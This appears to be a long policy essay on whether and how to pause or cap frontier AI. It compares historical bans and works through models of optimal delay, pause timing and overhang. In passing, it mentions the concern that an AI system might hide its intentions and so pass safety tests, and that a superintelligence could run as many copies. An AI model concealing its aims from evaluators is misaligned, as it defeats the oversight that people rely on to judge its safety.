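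The American ban on civil supersonic flight over land has lasted more than fifty years. An aircraft that flies faster than sound trails a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. In 1964 the government subjected Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for six months. The share of residents who said they could live with the booms fell from 91% to 73%, according to Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?*, and more than 5,000 people filed damage claims. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and the Federal Aviation Administration imposed the ban two years later.

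The FAA knew that its ban on supersonic flight over land might outlive its purpose. According to FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency wrote in 1973 that it did not object to speed itself. It limited speed because researchers could not identify an acceptable level of sonic boom, and it expected that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground. A compute cap likewise limits something measurable instead of the danger itself.

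The FAA asked for information on new noise standards for supersonic aircraft in 1986, proposed some in 1990 and withdrew them in 1994, saying it needed more research. Aircraft makers meanwhile learned how to keep sonic booms from reaching the ground by adjusting speed and altitude to the weather. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on civil supersonic flight over land by 3 December that year. The agency missed the deadline and published a proposal on 2 July 2026, with comments open until 17 August, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026) reported that a bill that would do the same was awaiting action in the Senate.

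The proposal would replace the speed limit with a limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot on the boom's pressure at the ground, about one-eighteenth of the pressure from Concorde's boom. The government has a better measure than it had in 1973, but it proposed the change only after a presidential order. Popular Science objects that the agency is acting before anyone has tested how communities respond to the new aircraft.

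The cost of the ban is unclear because it prevented anyone from testing the market for supersonic travel over land. The ban confined Concorde mostly to ocean routes, but even in the 1960s economists had doubted that supersonic airliners would pay for themselves. The only saving the FAA quantifies is about $2.4 million in paperwork. The loss was small if supersonic travel over land would have failed commercially anyway, but much bigger if revenue from a larger market would have funded quieter aircraft decades ago.

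European rules on genetically modified crops show that evidence can accumulate without changing policy much. The European Union stopped approving new modified crops in 1998. It resumed in 2004, but a 2015 law let each member country ban cultivation on its territory, and most did. European farmers commercially grow only one such crop, an insect-resistant maize, mainly in Spain. Meanwhile, farmers in the Americas have grown modified crops on a large scale since 1996, and scientific reviews have generally found approved varieties as safe to eat as conventional ones.

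Few Europeans had a strong reason to demand repeal. Europe imports large amounts of modified soy for animal feed, so shoppers hardly notice the ban, and the farmers who might gain from the crops are few and divided. In December 2025 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to relax the rules for many plants made with newer gene-editing methods, but not for those made with older methods. As with supersonic flight, the pressure for change came largely from a new version of the technology.

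Germany followed a short pause on nuclear power with a permanent ban. After the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, the government shut Germany's oldest reactors for three months. That summer, parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The pause had led Germany back to an earlier plan, since it had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power and had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before the accident.

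Radiation from Fukushima turned out to kill very few people, and by 2022 Germany urgently needed electricity because Russia had cut its gas supplies. Yet the government kept the last three reactors running only three and a half months longer than planned. The operators had spent a decade planning for closure, so running the reactors for longer would have required new fuel, safety reviews and staff. The closures probably caused deaths, because coal stations, whose pollution is deadlier, supplied some of the electricity that the reactors would have produced.

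Limits on germline editing are different because the evidence has not yet shown them to be unnecessary. Germline editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm, so any mistake can pass to later generations. In 2015, after the gene-editing tool CRISPR had made such changes much easier, scientists called for a halt. *Trust in Science* compares their call with the one in 1974. Also in 2015, the US Congress barred the FDA, which regulates medicines, from considering trials with edited embryos, and it has repeatedly renewed the ban.

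In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Laboratory work has since found that CRISPR can damage embryos' chromosomes. Limits on embryo editing have probably done little harm so far, because most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead. If editing became safe, that would be the first real test of whether governments would lift the limits.

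In the other four cases, the evidence moved at least partly in the technology's favour. Only one of these restrictions ended quickly, and the people who had imposed it also wanted the technology. The other three lasted for decades or became permanent, even though people could learn about the technology from other countries or from permitted tests. So λ, the chance of learning the truth, can be high while q is low.

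These cases don't give a reliable estimate of the percentage of bans that last. People are more likely to remember bans that caused long arguments than ones a government quietly dropped after a year. Bans on things that hardly anyone wanted look permanent, but they are weak evidence about bans on things in strong demand. Writers also tend to choose cases that suit their conclusions, and when a ban works, people may never see the benefits it prevented. Freitas-Groff's method avoids most of these problems because he did not pick policies by how long they lasted, but very few of the referendums he studied concerned anything like AI.

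### AI measures that ended quickly

The first major American rules on frontier AI lasted less than fifteen months. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He had promised to do so during his campaign, and no discovery about the safety of AI prompted the decision.

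Executive action is easy to undo because it needs no vote in Congress. This includes the government's suspension of foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, which officials imposed in a day. But a measure that one person can lift at any time may end while it is still needed. The 2023 order restricted very little, so its repeal is weak evidence about how a president would treat a cap that cost companies billions of dollars. The repeal does show that a measure can be ended quickly for reasons unrelated to evidence.

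### Could a pause on AI become permanent?

Matthew Barnett, the critic of delay who raised the comparison with the industrial revolution, thinks a pause might never end. In 2023 he estimated a 10 to 50% chance of a long ban, meaning legal limits with no fixed end date that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. A legislature might pass such a ban openly, or keep extending a pause meant to be short. It might also add safety rules until development became impractical, as happened to nuclear power in the United States.

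Barnett expects officials to extend the pause by default because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. The main fear is that a system might hide its intentions, and passing a test would not rule that out. Unused chips and methods would also build up during the pause, so lifting it would risk a sudden jump in capability, and officials would grow more nervous about ending it with each year of delay.

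Barnett's second worry is enforcement. As AI training becomes cheaper, more countries, and eventually small groups, could break a ban. Governments already fail to stop tax havens despite strong reasons to, and a country that broke an AI ban could gain much more than a tax haven does. Barnett concludes that a ban would probably need something like a global police state to last more than a few decades, and that the habits of such a state might persist after the ban ended. He admits that this depends on how well countries can cooperate, which is hard to predict.

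Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose institute drafted the treaty, agree in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, that such a regime can't last forever, and add that it shouldn't. They guess that keeping humanity at its present level forever would require "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities". They want a ban that lasts until biotechnology has produced much more intelligent people, who might be able to build superintelligence safely on the first attempt.

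This gives the ban an end, but nobody can say when such people would exist or whether they would succeed. Genetic engineering is one obvious way to produce them, but current limits on germline editing forbid it, so governments might have to lift that long-standing ban before they could lift the one on AI. If researchers found a way to make AI safe before then, the ban's supporters might still see no reason to change their plan.

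In *Can a technology really be stopped?* (from *If Anyone Builds It*), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a ban could be narrow enough that most people would hardly notice it, because most people do not own dozens of advanced AI chips. The United States, they note, already impedes new medicines, housing and nuclear power, and licenses hairdressers. These are fair examples of restriction without a police state. But Yudkowsky and Soares also think that many of these rules do more harm than good, and that the FDA causes more deaths than it prevents. If so, their examples support Barnett's other worry, that restrictions survive long after they have stopped being worthwhile.

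Others find Barnett's picture too dramatic and expect a long ban to be fairly uneventful. No American reactor whose construction began after 1978 produced power until 2023. Regulation made reactors uneconomic, without a war or a dictatorship, and life otherwise went on as normal. Nuclear innovation didn't simply move abroad and race ahead, either. Research depends on money, skilled people and a few places where they gather. A ban on frontier AI would send much of the money and talent to other industries, so progress in algorithms would slow too.

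This reply is persuasive for the first years of a ban but weaker later because, unlike a nuclear power station, a dangerous training run may within a few years become small enough to hide. Governments would then have to watch smaller and smaller sites or give up. Most of the historical precedents also lasted no more than about fifty years, so they can't show what a ban lasting centuries would require.

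### Why a restraint might end too early

A ban can also collapse while it is still needed. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union informally stopped testing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. Two years later, the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the air, under water and in space. It left out underground tests, which were harder for rivals to detect.

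Secret violations of a ban can be worse than open ones. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference. Individual scientists organised the conference, while states negotiated the treaty (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The treaty is still in force, but the Soviet Union secretly went on developing biological weapons after signing it.

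The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, thinks it may be too pessimistic to describe competition over AI as a prisoner's dilemma, as people often do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other side does. Carlsmith imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it alone, 60% if the rival builds it first, and 10% if both go slowly.

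The outcome depends on how much each country would dislike a world led by its rival. Suppose your country values a surviving world at 100 if it leads, and extinction at 0. Suppose also that if both countries go slowly, it values the surviving world halfway between one it leads and one its rival leads, and that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The table gives the expected values for your country.

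| What the countries do | If a rival-led world is worth 50 | If a rival-led world is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 67.5 | 45 |
| Only your country rushes | 50 | 50 |
| Both rush | 35 | 25 |
| Only the rival rushes | 20 | 0 |

When a rival-led world is worth 0, your country does better by rushing whatever the rival does. It gets 50 instead of 45 if the rival holds back, and 25 instead of 0 if the rival rushes. If the rival sees things the same way, both rush and get 25, although both would prefer the 45 they would get by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and they can escape it only if something outside the game, such as penalties, changes the incentives.

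When a rival-led world is worth 50, your country should go slowly if the rival does, because 67.5 is better than 50. It should still rush if the rival rushes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but who will each chase a hare if they expect the others to leave. With these numbers, your country should go slowly if it thinks the rival is at least 46% likely to do the same. The situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma only if a rival-led world is worth less than about 11.

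An agreement has to achieve more in a prisoner's dilemma than in a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, inspections that give each side reasonable confidence in the other may be enough, and Carlsmith warns that assuming the rival will cheat can bring about the race that everyone fears. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating even if it trusts the other to comply, so the agreement also needs punishments severe enough to outweigh that gain.

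Some leaders' payoffs may fit neither game. Suppose a leader thinks the chance of extinction is only 5%, no matter who builds superintelligence or how fast. If that leader values a rival-led world at 50, they would expect 95 from rushing alone and about 71 if both countries go slowly or both rush. They would gain nothing from a joint slowdown, and may refuse to sign an agreement or withdraw from one that a predecessor signed. Carlsmith's reasons why restraint would be hard to sustain for decades include changes of leadership, the number of countries that might eventually build dangerous AI, and the difficulty of checking research on algorithms.

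Progress in safety can also weaken an agreement. In the stag-hunt example, suppose that research during the slowdown makes rushing alone less dangerous, while going slowly still carries a 10% risk. Once your country believes that its chance of causing extinction by rushing alone has fallen below 32.5%, doing so is worth more than 67.5, so it has a reason to break the agreement. Partly successful safety research could therefore cause the agreement to collapse while the risk of extinction was still enormous.

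### What chance of repeal should a government assume?

Berry and Howell's figures are a reasonable place to start for an ordinary law with no end date. If each needless year loses 3%, as before, yearly chances of repeal of 1% and 5% are equivalent to a q of about 0.24 and 0.62. The danger needed to justify the cap is then between about 4 and 7%, compared with 1% if repeal were certain. The lower q is based on something closer to outright repeal, while the higher q counts any change to a programme, even one that would leave a cap largely in place.

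AI may do better than the average programme because some of the world's richest companies would press for repeal, and a rival's success could make the losses from a needless cap very visible. Europeans had much weaker reasons to demand modified crops. But safety would be harder to demonstrate for AI than for a quieter aircraft, and under the draft treaty either the United States or China could veto a higher limit. For an ordinary law, a q of around 0.5 seems a fair assumption, though 0.3 or 0.7 would also be defensible.

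A government should also ask whether a cap would be lifted only when the evidence supported lifting it. The break-even rule assumes that a cap on a dangerous technology stays in place, but the fate of Biden's order and the collapse of the test moratorium are reasons to doubt this. If w is the chance that the government lifts the cap even though the technology is dangerous, the cap in the worked example is worth 85.5q − 50w. It is then better than proceeding only if w is below about 47% when q is 0.8, or below about 13% when q is 0.6.

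If politicians are equally likely to lift the cap whatever the evidence, q and w are equal and the cap is worth at most 35.5, compared with 45 for proceeding at once. So making a cap easier to lift, for instance with a sunset clause, helps only if the decision to lift it depends at least partly on what people have learned.

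## How long a delay is worth its cost, and when should it start?

A government that can lift a cap still has to decide how long to keep it. In the worked example, delay was a single step that cost 10 and had quasi-option value because it revealed the truth. Delay can also give researchers time to make AI safer, but the harm from waiting grows every year, because people die who might have been saved by better medicine, and other catastrophes may come first. Recommended delays in models of this trade-off range from none to several decades, mostly because the models count different people and assume different death rates.

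### Bostrom's case for short delays

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive now. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette, as some writers do, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure ageing. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, and that with it everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and live another 1,400 years on average.

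If the only choice were between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it, launching would raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. This assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years if the launch went well. Few people would accept a risk that high, since doing so means treating 1,400 years of life as 35 times as valuable as 40. If people instead valued a lifespan by its square root, the limit would fall to 83%. If every year counted equally but superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

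Waiting can be better than either option if researchers are reducing the risk. In Bostrom's model, the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r. People die at a yearly rate m₀ (1/40) before superintelligence and m₁ (1/1,400) after a successful launch. The delay that maximises expected years of life is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. It follows from a simple comparison. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk falls each year by more than the share of people who would die that year and whom a successful launch would have saved. That stops being true when the risk has fallen to

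(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, this threshold is 18.6%. The starting risk affects how long it takes to reach the threshold, but not its level.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 36 years |
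| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Most of the optimal delays in the model are short even when the starting risk is high, because fast research soon makes the risk low enough to accept, while slow research reduces it little as people keep dying. But the risk accepted at launch can be very large. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, the optimal policy is to wait nine years and then launch with an 18.6% chance of killing everyone.

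In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for rushing and finds that position abhorrent. Readers on the forum LessWrong objected that people alive today also care whether their children and humanity survive them, which a count of their own remaining years leaves out. Others pointed to outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's view of ethics as the whole truth, but thought it worth working out what followed from it. The paper also says that it does not support any particular policy. The critics are right that nobody should set policy by this model alone, but its method also works for other values if one changes the numbers.

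### Carlsmith's marginal test

Carlsmith applies similar reasoning one year at a time. Another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than the risk from other causes during that year. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. He also assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war. Someone who cares only about people alive now should therefore want another year if it cuts the AI risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points, while the threshold for someone who cares only about humanity's long-run survival is 0.1 points.

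Both thresholds are probably a little high, because they are based on the assumption that superintelligence would eliminate these other dangers. Carlsmith thinks research could easily exceed both thresholds for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

The gain from each year of delay will probably shrink as researchers solve the easier problems. Suppose the risk starts at 20%, the first year removes 5 percentage points, and each later year removes 60% as much as the year before.

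| Year of delay | Cut in AI risk (points) | Risk at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 15.0% |
| 2 | 3.00 | 12.0% |
| 3 | 1.80 | 10.2% |
| 4 | 1.08 | 9.1% |
| 5 | 0.65 | 8.5% |
| 6 | 0.39 | 8.1% |
| 7 | 0.23 | 7.9% |
| 8 | 0.14 | 7.7% |
| 9 | 0.08 | 7.6% |

For people alive now, the delay should end after the fourth year, because the fifth would remove only 0.65 points. For humanity's long-run survival, it should end after the eighth year. If the spread of AI made biological weapons easier to build and raised the other risks to 0.3% a year, the delay should end after the sixth year instead.

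In each case the delay ends while the risk is still above 7%. Carlsmith criticises advocates of restraint who would wait for something like a formal proof of safety, however slowly the risk is falling. A remaining risk of 8% is a good reason to look for a better kind of research, or even to consider never building the system, but not to continue research that has almost stopped reducing the risk.

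Carlsmith also thinks Bostrom's death rate is too high. Bostrom uses a constant 2.5% a year because that gives an average of 40 more years of life. For delays of a few years, Carlsmith's lower figure is better, since Bostrom's own 170,000 deaths a day come to less than 0.8% of the population a year. Bostrom's constant rate overstates how many people would die early in a delay and understates how many would die decades later, when most people now alive would be old.

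### Future people, discounting and the size of the benefits

The death rate and several of Bostrom's other assumptions matter a great deal. The table applies his formula to research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Risk at which to stop waiting | Delay from a 20% risk | Delay from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's original | 18.6% | 8 months | 9 years |
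| Benefits discounted by 3% a year | 15.1% | 2.6 years | 11 years |
| Superintelligence adds only 20 years of life | 6.4% | 11 years | 20 years |
| 0.75% of people die each year | 6.0% | 11 years | 20 years |
| Only humanity's long-run survival counts | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years |

With a starting risk of 20%, replacing Bostrom's death rate with Carlsmith's lengthens the recommended delay from eight months to eleven years. The true delay would be somewhat shorter than eleven years, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. Even so, Bostrom's finding that delays should be short depends heavily on a death rate about three times the current one.

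The last row treats humanity as the patient, with a 0.1% yearly chance of dying from something else. It is probably too optimistic about research, because few fields remove a tenth of their remaining problems every year for three decades. If progress were only 3% a year, it would be best to stop waiting once the risk fell to about 3%. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) likewise found, to his surprise, that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity as a whole.

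Many people care about both present and future generations. In Carlsmith's test, someone who weighed them equally would use a threshold of about 0.43 points, halfway between the two thresholds, and would end the delay in the earlier example after five years.

In Bostrom's model, discounting lengthens the optimal delay because most of the benefit comes centuries from now. The effect can reverse if life after superintelligence is much better as well as longer, because an impatient person then wants the better life to start soon. With a 3% discount rate and a starting risk of 50%, making life twice as good shortens the optimal delay from about 11 years to 7.

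In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers how long a planner should run a risky AI, rather than how long to delay it. As Bostrom summarises the model, the AI speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends strongly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

A simple version of such a model shows why. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 8% a year with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that people initially value a year of life at five times a year's consumption. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile if the growth rate divided by the risk, here 8, exceeds the value of a year of life. That value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. If relative risk aversion is 1, it reaches 8 after about 37 years, by which time the total risk of extinction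 is 31%. If relative risk aversion is 2, it reaches 8 after only five years, with a total risk of 5%. Doubling the growth rate to 16% extends the 37 years to 69, but the five years only to six and a half.

Jones also found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI reduces mortality, because extra years of life hold their value better than extra consumption, which means little to somebody who is already rich. The loss from delay therefore depends more on medicine than on economic growth, which is a reason to allow medical AI during a pause. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. If medicine had already cut death rates to the level he expects after superintelligence, the best pause would be 6.3 years.

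### When a 12-month pause lowers the total risk

These models of delay treat the danger as a single event, the launch. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, spreads it over 18 months of development, from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outdoes top human experts at virtually every mental task. A company divides its computing power between serving customers, improving its models and safety research. The rate at which catastrophe threatens in any month is

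[h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The danger of having such a model in use is h, which accumulates over time. The danger of advancing to a stronger model is k, which accumulates as F rises. Safety research adds to S, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves all later danger. Extra computing power for safety research has diminishing returns. If the company raised safety research's share of its computing power from 5% to 100%, S would grow only 2.7 times as fast.

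During a pause, the company gains knowledge that makes all later development safer, but its current model stays dangerous. A pause lowers the total risk if that knowledge reduces later risk by more than the current model adds during the pause.

Gan takes his numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgements. He assumes that development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and that a 12-month pause at the start, with the usual safety effort, cuts this to 40%. To match that drop, he sets the productivity of safety research so that a month of research removes 8.3% of all later danger. From these assumptions, his model predicts that the risk would fall to 15% if the company moved the computing power it normally spends on improving its models into safety research during the pause.

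The same pause can raise the risk if it starts late. Pausing stops being worthwhile after month 15.9 of the 18 with the usual safety effort, after month 16.7 with the extra effort, and after month 14.8 if the freed computing power is used to serve customers instead. By then the current model is very dangerous, and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer. The exact months depend on Gan's assumption that the danger ends when development does. If the danger continued, late research would be worth more.

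Gan also asks whether a regulator could meet two limits at once, a monthly ceiling on the danger and a deadline under which no milestone arrives more than a year late, so that a rival can't overtake. Before any safety research, the danger from the final model is about 57 times the ceiling. Reducing it to the ceiling means halving it almost six times, which would take at least 17 of the 30 months the deadline allows, even if all computing power went to safety research. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

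One plan is to do only safety research for a year, then develop at the normal pace while all spare computing power goes to safety. This works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that minimum, the plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. Customers would get no service for 30 months and so lose 13% of the value of five years of service. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so no regulator can yet know whether it could keep both the risk and the loss this low.

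### Should a pause come early or late?

The best argument for pausing late is that researchers may learn much more from a dangerous system than from its weaker predecessors. Bostrom assumes that before AGI exists, research reduces the risk by 5 or 10% a year. Once researchers can study the system, the rate rises to 70% a year for about four months and 25% for another year, then falls. On these assumptions, the best pause usually starts when AGI exists and lasts between a few months and a few years. If developers could also choose when AGI arrived, Bostrom would often have them build it quickly and then pause, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

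If a pause comes too early and doesn't seem to have prevented any harm, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse a later one that they need more. The commentator felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, adds that an early pause stops people from finding out which capabilities are dangerous.

Gan tested how much a late start is worth by varying how much more productive safety research becomes as models improve and how much early knowledge still applies to later models.

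| Productivity of safety research at the end | Early knowledge that still applies | Best month to start a 12-month pause | Fall in risk if it starts at once | Fall in risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | 100% | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | 100% | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
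| Three times as high | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting helps noticeably only when late research is much more productive and early knowledge also fades, and even then it gains just three points. However, the earliest pause Gan considers begins once AI has automated software engineering. His results therefore favour pausing early in the dangerous period, which is compatible with Bostrom's advice not to stop years before it.

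Supporters of an earlier pause can point out that stopping gets harder as better algorithms make dangerous training runs easier to hide. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer defying the pause with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match the paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The background danger may also grow as AI puts biological weapons within reach of more people. Carlsmith gives this as a reason to pause earlier if there is going to be a pause at all. A late pause would also require companies and governments to stop when the commercial and military rewards for continuing are greatest.

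Whether an early or a late pause is better depends on how likely the late pause is to happen. Suppose that AGI is 18 months away and that any pause will become unenforceable two years from now. A pause that starts today lasts two years and, if it removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, removes 19% in total. A pause that starts when AGI arrives lasts only six months but, at Bostrom's faster rates, removes 34%. The late pause is therefore better only if the chance of achieving it is above about 56%. That chance could easily be lower, given how rarely governments have acted on past warnings about AI. Bostrom's faster rates are also guesses, and a smaller jump in productivity would favour the early pause even more.

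In Bostrom's models, a decision-maker who tests the system and adjusts the pause to the results always does better than one who sets its length in advance. Testing shortens the average wait in some scenarios, in one case from 6.3 years to 4.2, and lengthens it in others.

### Overhang

Overhang is unused capacity, such as chips or methods, that builds up during a restriction and could cause a sudden jump in capability when the restriction ends.

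felipecalerof argues that a short, early pause could therefore leave people with less time to study the models that matter most. Suppose capability normally rises by one step a year, and the crucial range is between 2 and 2.5 steps from now. Without a pause, the world spends six months in that range. If developers return to the old trend within six months of a two-year pause, they pass through the range in about five weeks and leave it on the same date as they would have anyway.

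The historical evidence suggests that such jumps are rare. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), a researcher searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which an outside event had halted a technology and rapid catch-up had followed, and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939 because of the Second World War. Engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft, and after a jet-powered car first took the record in 1963, speeds rose very quickly for two years. Progress then stopped again without having reached the old trend. In a later discussion, the researcher identified a possible partial case in the US navy between the world wars, but it did not change the conclusion.

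AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhang is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and skilled workers move to other fields, and the workers are slow to return. Makers of the technology's main input also lose customers, so the input improves more slowly.

The first reason should not reassure supporters of a temporary cap, because their case depends on the cap ending once it is no longer needed. The break-even rule favours a cap that governments lift promptly and completely, but that kind of cap is also the most likely to release an overhang.

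The last reason may not apply to AI. A commenter on the AI Impacts article objected that most technologies depend mainly on research into them, whereas AI may depend mainly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. In the discussion of *Against argument from overhang risk*, one side argued that a pause would reduce demand for chips. The other replied that companies would still want more chips to run existing models, and that the chip industry had originally grown on demand from video games. The reply is more convincing if a pause covers only training. So the record for other technologies is weak evidence that AI would not catch up. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* predicts that progress after a pause would fall somewhere between resuming its old rate and fully returning to the old trend, but does not say where.

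Rapid catch-up after a pause can reduce risk. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk of catastrophe by 4.7 points even if researchers learned nothing, because the company would have more chips afterwards and would spend less time at each dangerous level. The same pause would raise the risk if it started at about month 12.8 or later. This result assumes that each advance is equally dangerous at any speed, whereas people who worry about overhang think fast advances are more dangerous because they leave no time to adapt.

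Racing ahead may not prevent a jump in AI capabilities either. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the hardware used to train a superintelligence could run many copies of it once training ended. The AI might also discover much better algorithms.

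## Is it better to limit how far a technology goes or how fast?

A pause stops a technology's development for a time, and a fixed cap stops its growth at a certain size. A speed limit lets the technology keep growing, but only by a limited amount in each period. The best choice depends largely on how people find out whether the technology is dangerous: by waiting, by using it, or both.

### When people learn by waiting

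Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology improves faster, but it may have harmful uses that eventually cause a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that switched can go back, while the rest suffer permanent damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a random date, so every year without one makes people more confident that none will come, whether or not anyone is using the technology.

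Society should then adopt the technology gradually, starting where it could do the least damage. In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors that have switched can't go back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and the planner discounts the future at 4%. The table applies their formula to two versions of the new technology.

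| Years without a disaster | Chance that one still lies ahead | Best share of sectors if the technology improves by 2.6% a year | Best share if it improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Society should start using the faster-improving technology a little earlier but take about 15 years longer to adopt it fully, because permanent damage grows along with the technology. At a 4% discount rate, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71 times its first-year amount, compared with 500 times if it grows by 3.8% a year. Delaying adoption by a year loses only that year's benefits.

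The result depends on the harm growing with capability and exceeding the technology's benefits. If the harm is smaller than the benefits, the technology should be adopted faster when it improves faster. The dates are illustrative. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20% by doubling a survey estimate of existential risk from AI, and they leave out risk aversion, which matters a great deal in Jones's model of growth and extinction.

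In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms left to themselves would adopt a technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation, for example, could be profitable for social media companies but disastrous for democracy. A single tax on all sectors would slow adoption without changing the order, but a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors can change it. The model therefore supports limiting where people use a technology as well as how quickly it spreads.

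### When people learn by using it

The case for delay is weaker if people learn nothing by waiting. Gans (2024), *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models two periods, where wider use in the first makes people more likely to discover any harm before the second. Suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period but also does harm worth 5 if AI is dangerous, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If the chance of danger is 30%, full use in the first period loses 0.5 on average. But if full use reveals whether AI is dangerous, and people can then withdraw it if it is, they gain 0.63 on average in the second period. Full use is therefore worthwhile, even though AI looks harmful on the existing evidence.

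If people can't withdraw the AI, expecting to learn from its use makes optimists more careful and some pessimists bolder. With the same numbers and an 18% danger, a planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt AI fully, while one who expected to learn from use would start at about 58% of full scale. At a 22% danger, the first planner would not adopt AI at all, but the second would start at about 44%.

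Gans points out that laboratory tests can miss effects that depend on how people respond. A social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short test but change people's behaviour once it is widely used. By contrast, researchers can test a model for dangerous knowledge of biology without releasing it.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that can test its product on a limited number of users. The main model assumes that the developer can withdraw the product afterwards. A test with more users is more likely to reveal the risks, but each additional user adds less. Suppose the chance of revealing the risks is proportional to the square root of the number of users and reaches 100% at a million. A test on 10,000 people then has a 10% chance of revealing them, and a test on 250,000 has a 50% chance.

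The developer in this model underestimates the harm and bears little of it. Making it pay for the harm deters it too little because it doesn't expect to pay much. The regulator could adjust a tax to offset the developer's optimism, but it would need to know what the developer believed, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be more worried. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that the regulator choose between full release and a limited test, then use the results to approve or withdraw the product. They see Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a voluntary test of this kind.

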